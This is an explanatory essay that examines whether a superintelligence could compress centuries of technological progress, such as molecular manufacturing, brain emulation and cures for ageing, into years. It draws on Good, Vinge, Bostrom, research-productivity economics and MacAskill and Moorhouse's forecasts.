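# Molecular nanotechnology, brain emulation and other advanced technologies after a fast AI takeoff

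## What is claimed, and where the claim comes from

A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task, including scientific research. Nobody has built one, but since the early 1960s some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that the first superintelligence would soon lead to other inventions, including technologies that human researchers alone might need centuries to develop. The usual examples are an end to ageing, factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, computer models of individual human brains, and space probes that copy themselves.

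The claim has three steps:

1. AI overtakes human researchers.
2. Research then runs far faster than before, because machines do the thinking.
3. People or machines build what the research has worked out.

Writers often treat the steps as one claim, but any one of them can fail while the others hold. AI might level off below the best human researchers. It might surpass them but speed up research only a little, because experiments still take years to finish. Or research might speed up greatly and produce excellent plans that no existing factory can carry out.

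The second step does not strictly need a superintelligence either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in under a decade, starting from AI that can merely stand in for human researchers in very large numbers.

### Good and Vinge

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They could educate this last machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, meaning progress far faster than ever before, with medicine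 making "giant strides every month". He seems to have taken the practical results for granted, since the problems he went on to discuss were overpopulation, once disease had gone, and unemployment, once the machines had designed efficient robots.

He guessed the date would be 1978. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note under the essay saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the doubt is still serious, and it applies to the second step.

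In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The passage is about machines that design machines, and only the phrase "last invention" extends it to other technologies, such as medicine and spacecraft.

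The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that passage and gave a separate argument for the second step. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each trial has to happen in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then probably come within the next century. Vinge called this event the Singularity. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first tried the theme in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

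His analogy works well for problems with known rules. Without them, a mind can't simulate the problem reliably and has to experiment, which it can do only as fast as physical processes allow.

Vinge also described how a takeoff might fail to happen. Some of his contemporaries suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to continue it, leaving the world with some very powerful machines but no takeoff.

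Both of Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine have passed. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that ends in about four years.

### Bostrom's lists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the technologies. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the first superintelligence would probably develop, and speedily, any technology that people can currently foresee, along with many that they cannot. He then gave a list. A second list came from Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge that shares its title with his later book. He gave a third in his TED talk of 2015, which survives in transcript as Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter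 than we are?*

| | 2003 paper | 2009 essay | 2015 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | yes, as the source of all the rest | yes | self-replicating nanobots |
| Medicine | elimination of ageing and disease | medical nanotechnology | cures for ageing |
| Uploading (copying a particular brain into a computer) | yes | yes | yes |
| Space | travel and self-reproducing probes | self-replicating probes | colonisation |
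| Weapons | able to disarm a nuclear power | of all kinds | – |
| Changes to human minds and bodies | fine control of mood, emotion and motivation | human enhancement | – |
| Virtual reality | yes | yes | – |
| Very powerful computers | yes | – | – |
| Reviving cryonics patients | yes | – | – |

In the 2003 list, Bostrom presented all the other entries as applications of "mature molecular manufacturing", meaning machines that build things by putting molecules where the design calls for them. His footnote cites Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). If molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible, those entries would lose the basis they share. The later lists include it alongside the other technologies, several of which might be achievable without it.

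A technology belongs on such a list if no known law of physics forbids it and nobody can build it yet. This excludes perpetual motion machines, which would violate known physics, and electric cars, which already exist. Bostrom wrote in 2009 of "theoretically possible technologies". In the talk, according to the Amara transcript, he granted that the items sound like science fiction but called them "consistent with the laws of physics". He said that humans might have developed them eventually and that a superintelligence might develop them quite rapidly, which he called "a telescoping of the future". In an undated remark that the interviewer Vikas Shah published, he went further and spoke of developments that had once seemed "millennia away".

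If a technology is physically possible, enough work might achieve it, but that doesn't establish how much work is needed or how much of it is thinking. Some of the listed technologies also depend on facts that no general law settles. For example, cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, but whether revival is ever possible depends on how much of the brain's structure survived the freezing.

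A civilisation that had developed nearly every technology of this kind would have reached technological maturity, meaning it would have close to every capability that physics allows. Bostrom used the phrase in the talk for what a superintelligence might attain. A world could gain one or two of the listed technologies and change a great deal as a result, but still be far from maturity.

### How fast is a fast takeoff?

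Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives his three classes:

- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

Many later writers use "fast" for a takeoff of a few months, which Bostrom classed as moderate. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "fast" may therefore expect it to take the same amount of time.

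Bostrom modelled the process with a simple ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement, unless the difficulty rises too; if both double, the rate stays the same. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply, first because success would attract money and attention, and later because the AI would pass a point he called crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He expected difficulty to hold steady or fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

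The ratio is true by definition, so the argument rests on those two expectations. *Superintelligence 6* disputes the argument and identifies its weakest assumption as the claim that AI would either improve explosively before crossover or already be close to it. The post also looks briefly at whether extra effort speeds up research. Public funding for renewable energy jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, yet measures of technical progress show surprisingly little sign of it, and some follow an almost straight line. Although this was a quick look at one field, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that more effort brings proportionally more progress.

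Takeoff concerns what AI can do, and the technologies come afterwards. An AI could in principle go from human level to superintelligence in a week and still be twenty years from the first cure for ageing. It is easy to conflate the two, as Bostrom did in 2003 when he wrote that the passage to full superintelligence, "with revolutionary applications", might take days rather than years.

### Thinking faster, and thinking in more places

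Calendar time is time as the outside world measures it, and subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind fits into it. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) reproduces an illustration from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup. The cup would sink towards the carpet for several hours, long enough for the watcher to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is too long for a fall from table height, which lasts about four tenths of a second, or a little over an hour at that speed. Such a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times a million is roughly 900 years.

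A researcher running at 10,000 times human speed would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and a one-day experiment would take 27 subjective years. The technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to the whole argument on these grounds. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he held that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because slower processes will soon limit it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

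The very large multiples come from comparing components. Bostrom said in the talk that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals move along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, but in a computer they can approach the speed of light. Both comparisons give ratios in the millions. However, it may take a great many transistor operations to do the work of one neuron, so components that are a million times faster would not necessarily make a thinker a million times faster.

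Running more copies is a different kind of gain from running faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Ten bakers will finish an order for a hundred cakes much sooner than one baker, but they are little help with a single cake. In research, copies suit tasks that divide into parts, such as testing ten thousand candidate designs on a computer, while speed suits tasks in which each step has to wait for the last.

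Bostrom also argued in 2003 that once the first artificial mind exists, making another would cost almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it. In the 2009 essay he added that each copy can begin with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a new human researcher must first spend twenty-odd years in education.

Having more minds or faster ones does not guarantee better thinking. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after living through a thousand years. He called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different.

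### What it means for a technology to arrive

A technology can arrive in three stages: a sound design, one working prototype, and production in numbers large enough to matter. For a new type of house, for example, an architect may finish the drawings in a few months. A builder then puts up a single show house and finds the errors in the drawings. Building an estate of five hundred takes land, bricks, crews and several years.

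Forecasts about superintelligence seldom specify whether they mean that a technology will be designed, prototyped or mass-produced. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would "develop" technologies, and in the remark that Shah published he said that they could be "realized in short order". Either phrase could refer to a finished design or to a product in wide use. Fast thinking could accomplish most of the design work if the underlying science is known, but a prototype also requires a laboratory and materials, and mass production requires an industry. A prediction that superintelligence would deliver some technology within a year might therefore be reasonable if it means a design, but wildly optimistic if it means a product.

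### How near the first step is

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum essay against Bostrom's book, cited sixty years of slow but steady progress in AI. Progress since 2019 fits that description poorly. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, but by March 2025 they outscored experts with doctorates. These tests measure how well models answer questions set by others, which is only part of a researcher's job.

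## Why people alone might need centuries

The human-rate baseline for a technology is the time people alone would take to develop it if they continued at about the present pace. Any claim that a superintelligence would save centuries depends on this baseline, but people who make the claim rarely estimate it. Bostrom's "millennia away", in the remark that Shah published, reads as a figure of speech rather than an estimate. In his essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he wrote only "quickly", without saying how long people alone would take.

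MacAskill and Moorhouse come closer to a definition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They define a century of progress as everything the world would have by 2125 if technology kept advancing at roughly the rate of the last hundred years. This defines an amount of progress but not which technologies it includes, so a cure for ageing might belong to the first such century or to the fifth.

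"Centuries" is mostly an assumption, though there are reasons for it. The phrase "present pace" could mean either that the number of researchers stays the same or that progress continues at its present rate. These baselines are very different, because the United States has kept its progress fairly steady since the 1930s only by continually adding researchers.

### Tools that need other tools

Some inventions depend on earlier ones. In 1912 physicists discovered that crystals scatter X-rays in regular patterns. About forty years later, X-ray images helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA. Frederick Sanger published a practical method for reading DNA in 1977, using an enzyme that biochemists had isolated in the 1950s. Automatic sequencing machines followed in the 1980s, and an international project completed its map of the human genome in 2003, 91 years after the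 X-ray discovery. A thousand extra researchers in 1912 could not have gone straight to sequencing the genome, because nobody yet knew that genes consist of DNA.

If a technology needs ten steps in strict order and each takes twenty years, developing it will take two hundred years. More people will help only if they shorten the individual steps.

The weakness of this argument is that people can see such a chain only in hindsight. They can't count the steps that remain for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody in 1912 was trying to read a genome, and most of the tools came from people with other aims, so a deliberate effort might have found a shorter route.

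### How many people do research

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world has roughly ten million working researchers, and human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Their tables use 4%, a rate at which the workforce doubles about every 17 years.

To see what such growth does to the baseline, take an imaginary technology that needs one million researcher-years of work, in a field with 1,000 researchers. With constant staff, it takes 1,000 years. If the staff grows by 4% a year, the total after *t* years is:

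*researcher-years completed = 1,000 × (e^(0.04t) − 1) ÷ 0.04*

On these assumptions, this reaches one million after about 93 years, when the field employs 41,000 people. Half of all the work happens in the last 17 years.

The 93-year estimate assumes that the imaginary field keeps growing until the job is done. If growth stopped after 50 years, the job would take 164 years. About one person in 800 is a researcher today. If the world's population stayed at eight billion and the number of researchers kept growing by 4% a year, everybody on Earth would be a researcher in about 167 years. A small field can grow for longer by recruiting from other fields, but research as a whole can't.

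The population may also fall. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones examined what would happen to growth if world population shrank instead of leveling off at eight to ten billion, which is the conventional view. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to remain constant. The 2019 United Nations figures he used were 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

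In Jones's model, everyone contributes some ideas, and ideas make everyone more productive. When the population is constant, living standards rise without limit, although more and more slowly if ideas are getting harder to find. When the population shrinks, people find fewer new ideas each year, and the total number of ideas approaches a ceiling. Jones found that if population falls by 1% a year and productivity initially grows by 1% a year, income per person would end up only 60 to 90% above today's level. If ideas do not get harder to find, it would end up 170% above today's level.

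The same thing happens in the imaginary field if the number of researchers falls from 1,000 by 1% a year. They will only ever complete 100,000 researcher-years, a tenth of the work, so the technology never arrives.

Jones presented this result as a possible future. A shrinking population could put a larger share of its people into research, which his simple model does not include. That would delay the ceiling, perhaps by a long time, since the present share is so small.

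### Ideas that get harder to find

The imaginary field also gets as much progress from its last researcher-year as from its first. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper whose four authors include the same Charles Jones. They began with a simple equation:

*rate of growth = research productivity × number of researchers*

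"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it. In most cases, it takes that number to be how many researchers a field's research and development spending could have hired at the average earnings of highly educated workers. If ideas were no harder to find than before, research productivity would stay constant, and a field with eighteen times the researchers would advance eighteen times as fast.

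*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* uses computer chips as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Other ways of adding up the industry's research gave figures from 8 to 26, apart from two extreme ones that covered only one or two firms. The paper's journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also gives a figure of more than 18.

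"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the US economy by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. For crops, it uses yield per acre. For heart disease, it measures progress by the years of life saved as death rates fell, and research effort by the number of scientific publications.

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
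|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Wheat, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton, including pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 5-fold | down 5-fold |

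In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, which doubles it only every 16 years, and economic growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the sampled listed US firms that reported research spending.

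Cancer research was another exception, besides cotton. The years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas may get easier to find in some areas before they get harder. Several of the technologies on Bostrom's lists belong to young fields, where ideas may still be getting easier to find.

#### How steeply the difficulty rises

Chips show a rapid fall in research productivity partly because the industry put so much research into them. To separate the two effects, Bloom and colleagues estimated a number, β, for how steeply the difficulty rises as a technology improves. When the technology gets 1% better, research productivity falls by β per cent. They put β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the whole economy and 7.2 for corn, counting only research on seeds. In the model they used, steady progress runs at:

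*rate of progress = growth rate of researchers ÷ β*

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, a technology as easy to improve as chips gets 20% better each year and a thousand times better in 35 years. A technology with the β of the whole economy improves by 1.2% a year and needs almost 600 years for the same gain. The workforce could not keep growing for that long, so the gain would take even longer.

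This is one rough way to derive "centuries" from data. A thousandfold rise in the productivity of an entire economy is a far bigger change than a thousandfold improvement in one tool. Nobody knows β for molecular manufacturing or for a cure for ageing, and existing estimates of β differ by a factor of more than thirty.

#### Is the difficulty really in the ideas?

Some of the same figures could have other explanations. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets have become less effective at turning breakthroughs into productivity. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their position. If so, slow economic growth is weak evidence of how long an invention takes, because the inventions exist but aren't spreading.

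That explanation works better for the economy-wide figures than for chips, where the number of transistors measures the technology directly. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed the Bloom paper and related work in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, and his title is a fair summary of the evidence.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy described a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every invention requires a great many tasks, and none can be skipped. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who used to do them move to the tasks that remain. If every task also takes 1% more hours each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at about 2%. On this model, some of the past century's progress would have come from handing research work, such as calculation, to machines, so people with no further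 automation would progress more slowly than the record suggests.

### How far the answer moves

The table applies these considerations to the imaginary technology. Every row starts with 1,000 researchers, and the job takes one million researcher-years unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Constant staff | 1,000 |
| Staff grows 1% a year | 240 |
| Staff grows 2% a year | 152 |
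| Staff grows 4% a year | 93 |
| 4% growth for 50 years, then constant staff | 164 |
| 4% growth, but doubling the staff raises output by only 68% | 114 |
| 4% growth, but each researcher's output falls 4% a year | 1,000 |
| 4% growth, ten times the work | 150 |
| 4% growth, a tenth of the work | 40 |
| Staff shrinks 1% a year | never |

The row with 68% allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, using a value that Bloom and colleagues tried as a check on their own results. The row in which output falls by 4% a year is harsher than their model. In their model, difficulty rises with progress rather than with time, so it rises more slowly when a field slows down.

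Growth makes the size of the job matter less. With constant staff, ten times the work takes ten times as long, but with 4% annual growth it adds only 57 years. The growth rate and how long it can continue matter more.

### From a sound idea to a working machine

A sound design can go unbuilt for more than a century. By 1849 Charles Babbage had drawn up plans for his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator for producing mathematical tables, but nobody built it in his lifetime. The Science Museum in London completed the calculating section in 1991, more than 140 years after he designed it. The museum followed his drawings and kept to a precision that workshops of his day could have achieved, and the section worked.

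Hardly any of that delay was spent on research. The British government had spent about £17,000 on Babbage's first engine without getting a finished machine, and it would not pay for another. His more ambitious Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that he began designing in the 1830s, was also never built. Engineers finally built general-purpose computers in the 1940s, using electrical parts that Babbage never had.

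Physicists have done a great deal of research on generating electricity from fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. The British physicists George Thomson and Moses Blackman applied for a patent on a fusion reactor in 1946, and eighty years later no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid. Physicists needed both thought and a series of enormous machines to learn how very hot gas behaves.

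Nuclear fission went much faster. Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, a team in Chicago had a reactor running four years later, and the first bomb test followed in July 1945.

These cases show that a sound idea can go unbuilt for a century or more. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember Babbage and fusion for their long delays. Records of completed delays are biased the other way, toward short ones, because they leave out ideas that are still unbuilt. And the length of a delay doesn't show its cause. Babbage mainly needed money, whereas better thinking might have brought fusion forward by decades.

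### The case against centuries

In 1925 there was no penicillin, jet aircraft or digital computer. Nobody knew the structure of DNA or had split a uranium atom. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists these advances along with satellites, the internet, genetic engineering and oral contraceptives, all from a single century of human research. An educated person who heard this list in 1925 might well have guessed that people would need several centuries to achieve everything on it.

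The growth figures understate how much technology changed in this century. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy pointed out that ninety years of growth at 2% a year "was enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships". That growth compounds to about a sixfold rise in income. Modest growth can therefore accompany very large changes in what people can build, which is a reason not to read Jones's ceiling on income as an equally low ceiling on technology.

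Experts have also been too pessimistic about their own fields. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before the Chicago reactor. More recently, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, AI models improved on hard science questions faster than most people had predicted. Experts have been too optimistic as well, as Good was when he guessed 1978 for a thinking machine. These few examples can't establish which error is more common, but they show that even the people closest to a technology can be wrong by decades about events only a few years away. A forecast of three centuries therefore deserves much less confidence than a forecast of a few years.

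The baseline also depends on how much people want the technology. The imaginary field had 1,000 researchers, about 0.01% of the world's total. If governments raised that to 100,000, or 1% of all researchers, the field could complete a million researcher-years in a decade without AI. The United States expanded fission research in a similar way during World War II. But if the research consists of ten steps that must be done in order, most of the extra 99,000 people would spend the decade waiting for others to finish earlier steps.

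## How AI researchers could compress the work

Faster thinkers can shorten a chain of steps that has to run in order, which extra staff can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, considered a human mind running a million times faster than normal. It would experience a year every 31 seconds and a century in under an hour.

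Running more copies is the other way to add research effort. A million copies of a competent researcher, each working at 50 times human speed, would do a million researcher-years of work in about a week. The imaginary technology in the previous section needed the same amount of work, which took 93 years with 4% growth in staff.

In that week, though, each copy would think for only about one subjective year, which is too short for a long chain of ideas. The table compares three workforces on the same million researcher-years of work and on a chain of ideas that would take one person 200 years to think through.

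| Workforce | A million researcher-years | A 200-year chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| All ten million human researchers | 5 weeks | 200 years |
| A million copies at 50 times human speed | 1 week | 4 years |
| One mind at a million times human speed | 1 year | 1 hour 45 minutes |

Both sums leave out the hardware. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A million copies running at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million brains, so even at the brain's energy efficiency they would draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. The sums also assume that copies never duplicate one another's work or have to wait for experiments.

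### From 4% a year to 25-fold

Neither sum explains where the copies would come from. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate their number from trends in the AI industry, as they stood in early 2025. Developers first train a model, which means building it from data, and then run it, which the industry calls inference. Both were getting cheaper or bigger every year:

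- The computing power in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability about threefold a year. Together with the bigger runs, this was like multiplying training power more than tenfold a year.
- The price of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words). Less than three years later, a better model cost $0.04.
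- The hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year.

If companies used all of these gains to run more copies of equally able models, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). Suppose AI research effort has just matched that of the world's ten million human researchers. A year later it would equal the effort of 250 million researchers, and a year after that, about six billion.

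MacAskill and Moorhouse describe 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort as at least 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because the first is an increase of 2,400% a year and the second an increase of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, since AI research effort would double every 11 weeks and human research effort doubles about every 17 years.

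The tenfold fall in running costs is the weakest input. It comes from a price comparison that relies on one multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a small, cheap model can match an older one on a test without matching it in research. A note to the paper also gives a less favourable rule, that developers need four times the effective training compute to halve a model's running costs. By that rule, each year running costs would fall only about threefold and the number of copies would grow about eightfold.

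Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements add another factor of three a year. The estimate also assumes that companies use every gain to run more copies of a model, when fewer copies of a smarter model might produce more research.

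In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case for the decade after AI matches human researchers, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware for running models doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper has ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in the paper's table multiply to ten million.) In the aggressive case, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year for the whole decade and increases a hundred trillion-fold in total.

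### How much effort buys a century

Duplicated work, which economists call stepping on toes, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which they call fishing out, both reduce what extra effort achieves. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both into one formula, an *idea production function*:

*growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)*

- *A* is the level of technology, which they measure by total factor productivity.
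- *S* is research effort.
- *α* is a constant that sets the scale.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how far duplication cuts the gain from extra effort. At 1 there is no duplication. They use 0.75, which means that ten times the effort gives 5.6 times the progress.
- *β* (beta) measures rising difficulty, as before. They use 2.4.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the β of 3.4 in the previous section in their 2017 working paper, assuming no duplication. They later estimated 3.1 on the same assumption. That later estimate drops to 2.4 when λ is 0.75, because duplication then explains part of the fall in research productivity.

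To get a century of progress into a decade, technology has to advance at ten times its usual rate for ten years. The notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* work out the effort as follows:

1. With research effort growing by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of λ × 4% ÷ β, or 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. The target is therefore 12.5%.
2. To reach 12.5% immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), which is 21.5.
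3. To stay there while ideas get harder to find, effort has to grow ten times as fast as it does today. Growth of 40% a year for ten years is a factor of 1.4^10, or 28.9.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 28.9 gives about 620, which the paper rounds to 600.

A sudden jump in effort is unrealistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if effort grew smoothly instead, it would have to roughly double every year, rising a thousandfold over the decade. Solving their formula exactly gives a somewhat higher requirement, about 2,700-fold. Both figures are far smaller than the ten-million-fold growth in the conservative case.

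In that case, they calculate, technology would reach about 50 times its starting level within ten years, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the present pace. The 50-fold figure matches a calculation in yearly steps. Solving the equation continuously gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years.

The value of β makes no difference to the 600, because the target is a multiple of today's pace, which already reflects how hard ideas are to find. The value of λ makes a large difference:

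| λ | Tenfold effort multiplies progress by | Effort needed for a century in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 290-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 620-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2,900-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 290,000-fold |

Even the figure in the last row is well below ten million-fold, so the result holds despite a great deal of duplicated work, provided that λ does not change with the number of researchers.

The model makes a big assumption by applying historical estimates, which come from a period when research effort rose roughly twentyfold, to a ten-million-fold rise. If a million copies have already tried every promising approach to a problem, the next million may add almost nothing. Copies of one model also tend to think alike, so they might duplicate one another's work more often than people do. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication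 among human researchers is actually a fall in average ability, since the most talented people become researchers first. That fall wouldn't happen with AI, because extra copies would be as able as the first.

They allow another factor of ten because experiments and equipment slow progress, which raises their requirement to 10,000-fold. They conclude that at least a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

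### The software feedback loop

In the conservative case, AI never speeds up its own improvement. But if AI systems took over the work of improving AI software, each improvement would increase the research effort available for the next one, even without new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop.

A feedback loop in which a technology speeds up its own improvement can fizzle out. For example, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which Xerox released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library. It presumably did the same for the people at Xerox designing the next photocopier, yet progress in photocopiers never exploded. An AI loop might fade in the same way. Suppose the first generation of AI researchers makes its successors twice as good, the next makes its successors 1.5 times as good, the one after that 1.25 times, and the extra gain keeps halving.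 The total improvement stays below fivefold, no matter how many generations follow.

The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software, many times in a row. In the formula, if research effort *S* rises in proportion to the quality of the software *A*, the growth rate of *A* varies with A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ is 1, software as easy to improve as chips (β = 0.2) would take off, but software as hard to improve as the whole economy (β = 3.4) would not.

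MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. If one started, they think it could continue for a long time, because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that Good's intelligence explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

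Fast progress doesn't prove that a self-improvement loop has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. A company with very productive staff could advance rapidly with a number below 1, and another company's number could pass 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

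### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky imagined researchers who run on computers and double the speed of those computers after every two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. The scenario omits the years needed to build a chip factory and assumes that doubling the speed never gets harder. With a β of 0.2, each doubling needs 15% more work than the last, and the series still ends after 4.7 years. With a β of 3.4, each doubling takes more than five times as much calendar time as the one before.

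Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats self-improvement as an investment and considers whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough to make the next improvement. His main evidence came from human evolution. Brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and each further gain in ability did not seem to take natural selection longer than the last. He inferred that the returns to a better mind don't shrink quickly. He gave less weight to the history of science, in which the number of researchers has grown enormously while their brains have stayed the same.

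Yudkowsky's best-known opponent is the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and replied in later posts. Hanson accepts that growth could speed up enormously. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he suggested that the world economy, which doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month. But while Yudkowsky expected that a single project could improve itself until it outstripped everyone else, Hanson expects many firms to improve different parts and trade them, so that the whole economy speeds up together.

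In *Irreducible Detail* (2013), Hanson argued that a capable system gets most of its ability from a very large number of pieces with specific uses, and little from a few general insights. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a reply to Bostrom's book, he added that "intelligence" is an average over many abilities. Improving all of them would take many separate inventions, and he saw no reason why one team would make them all.

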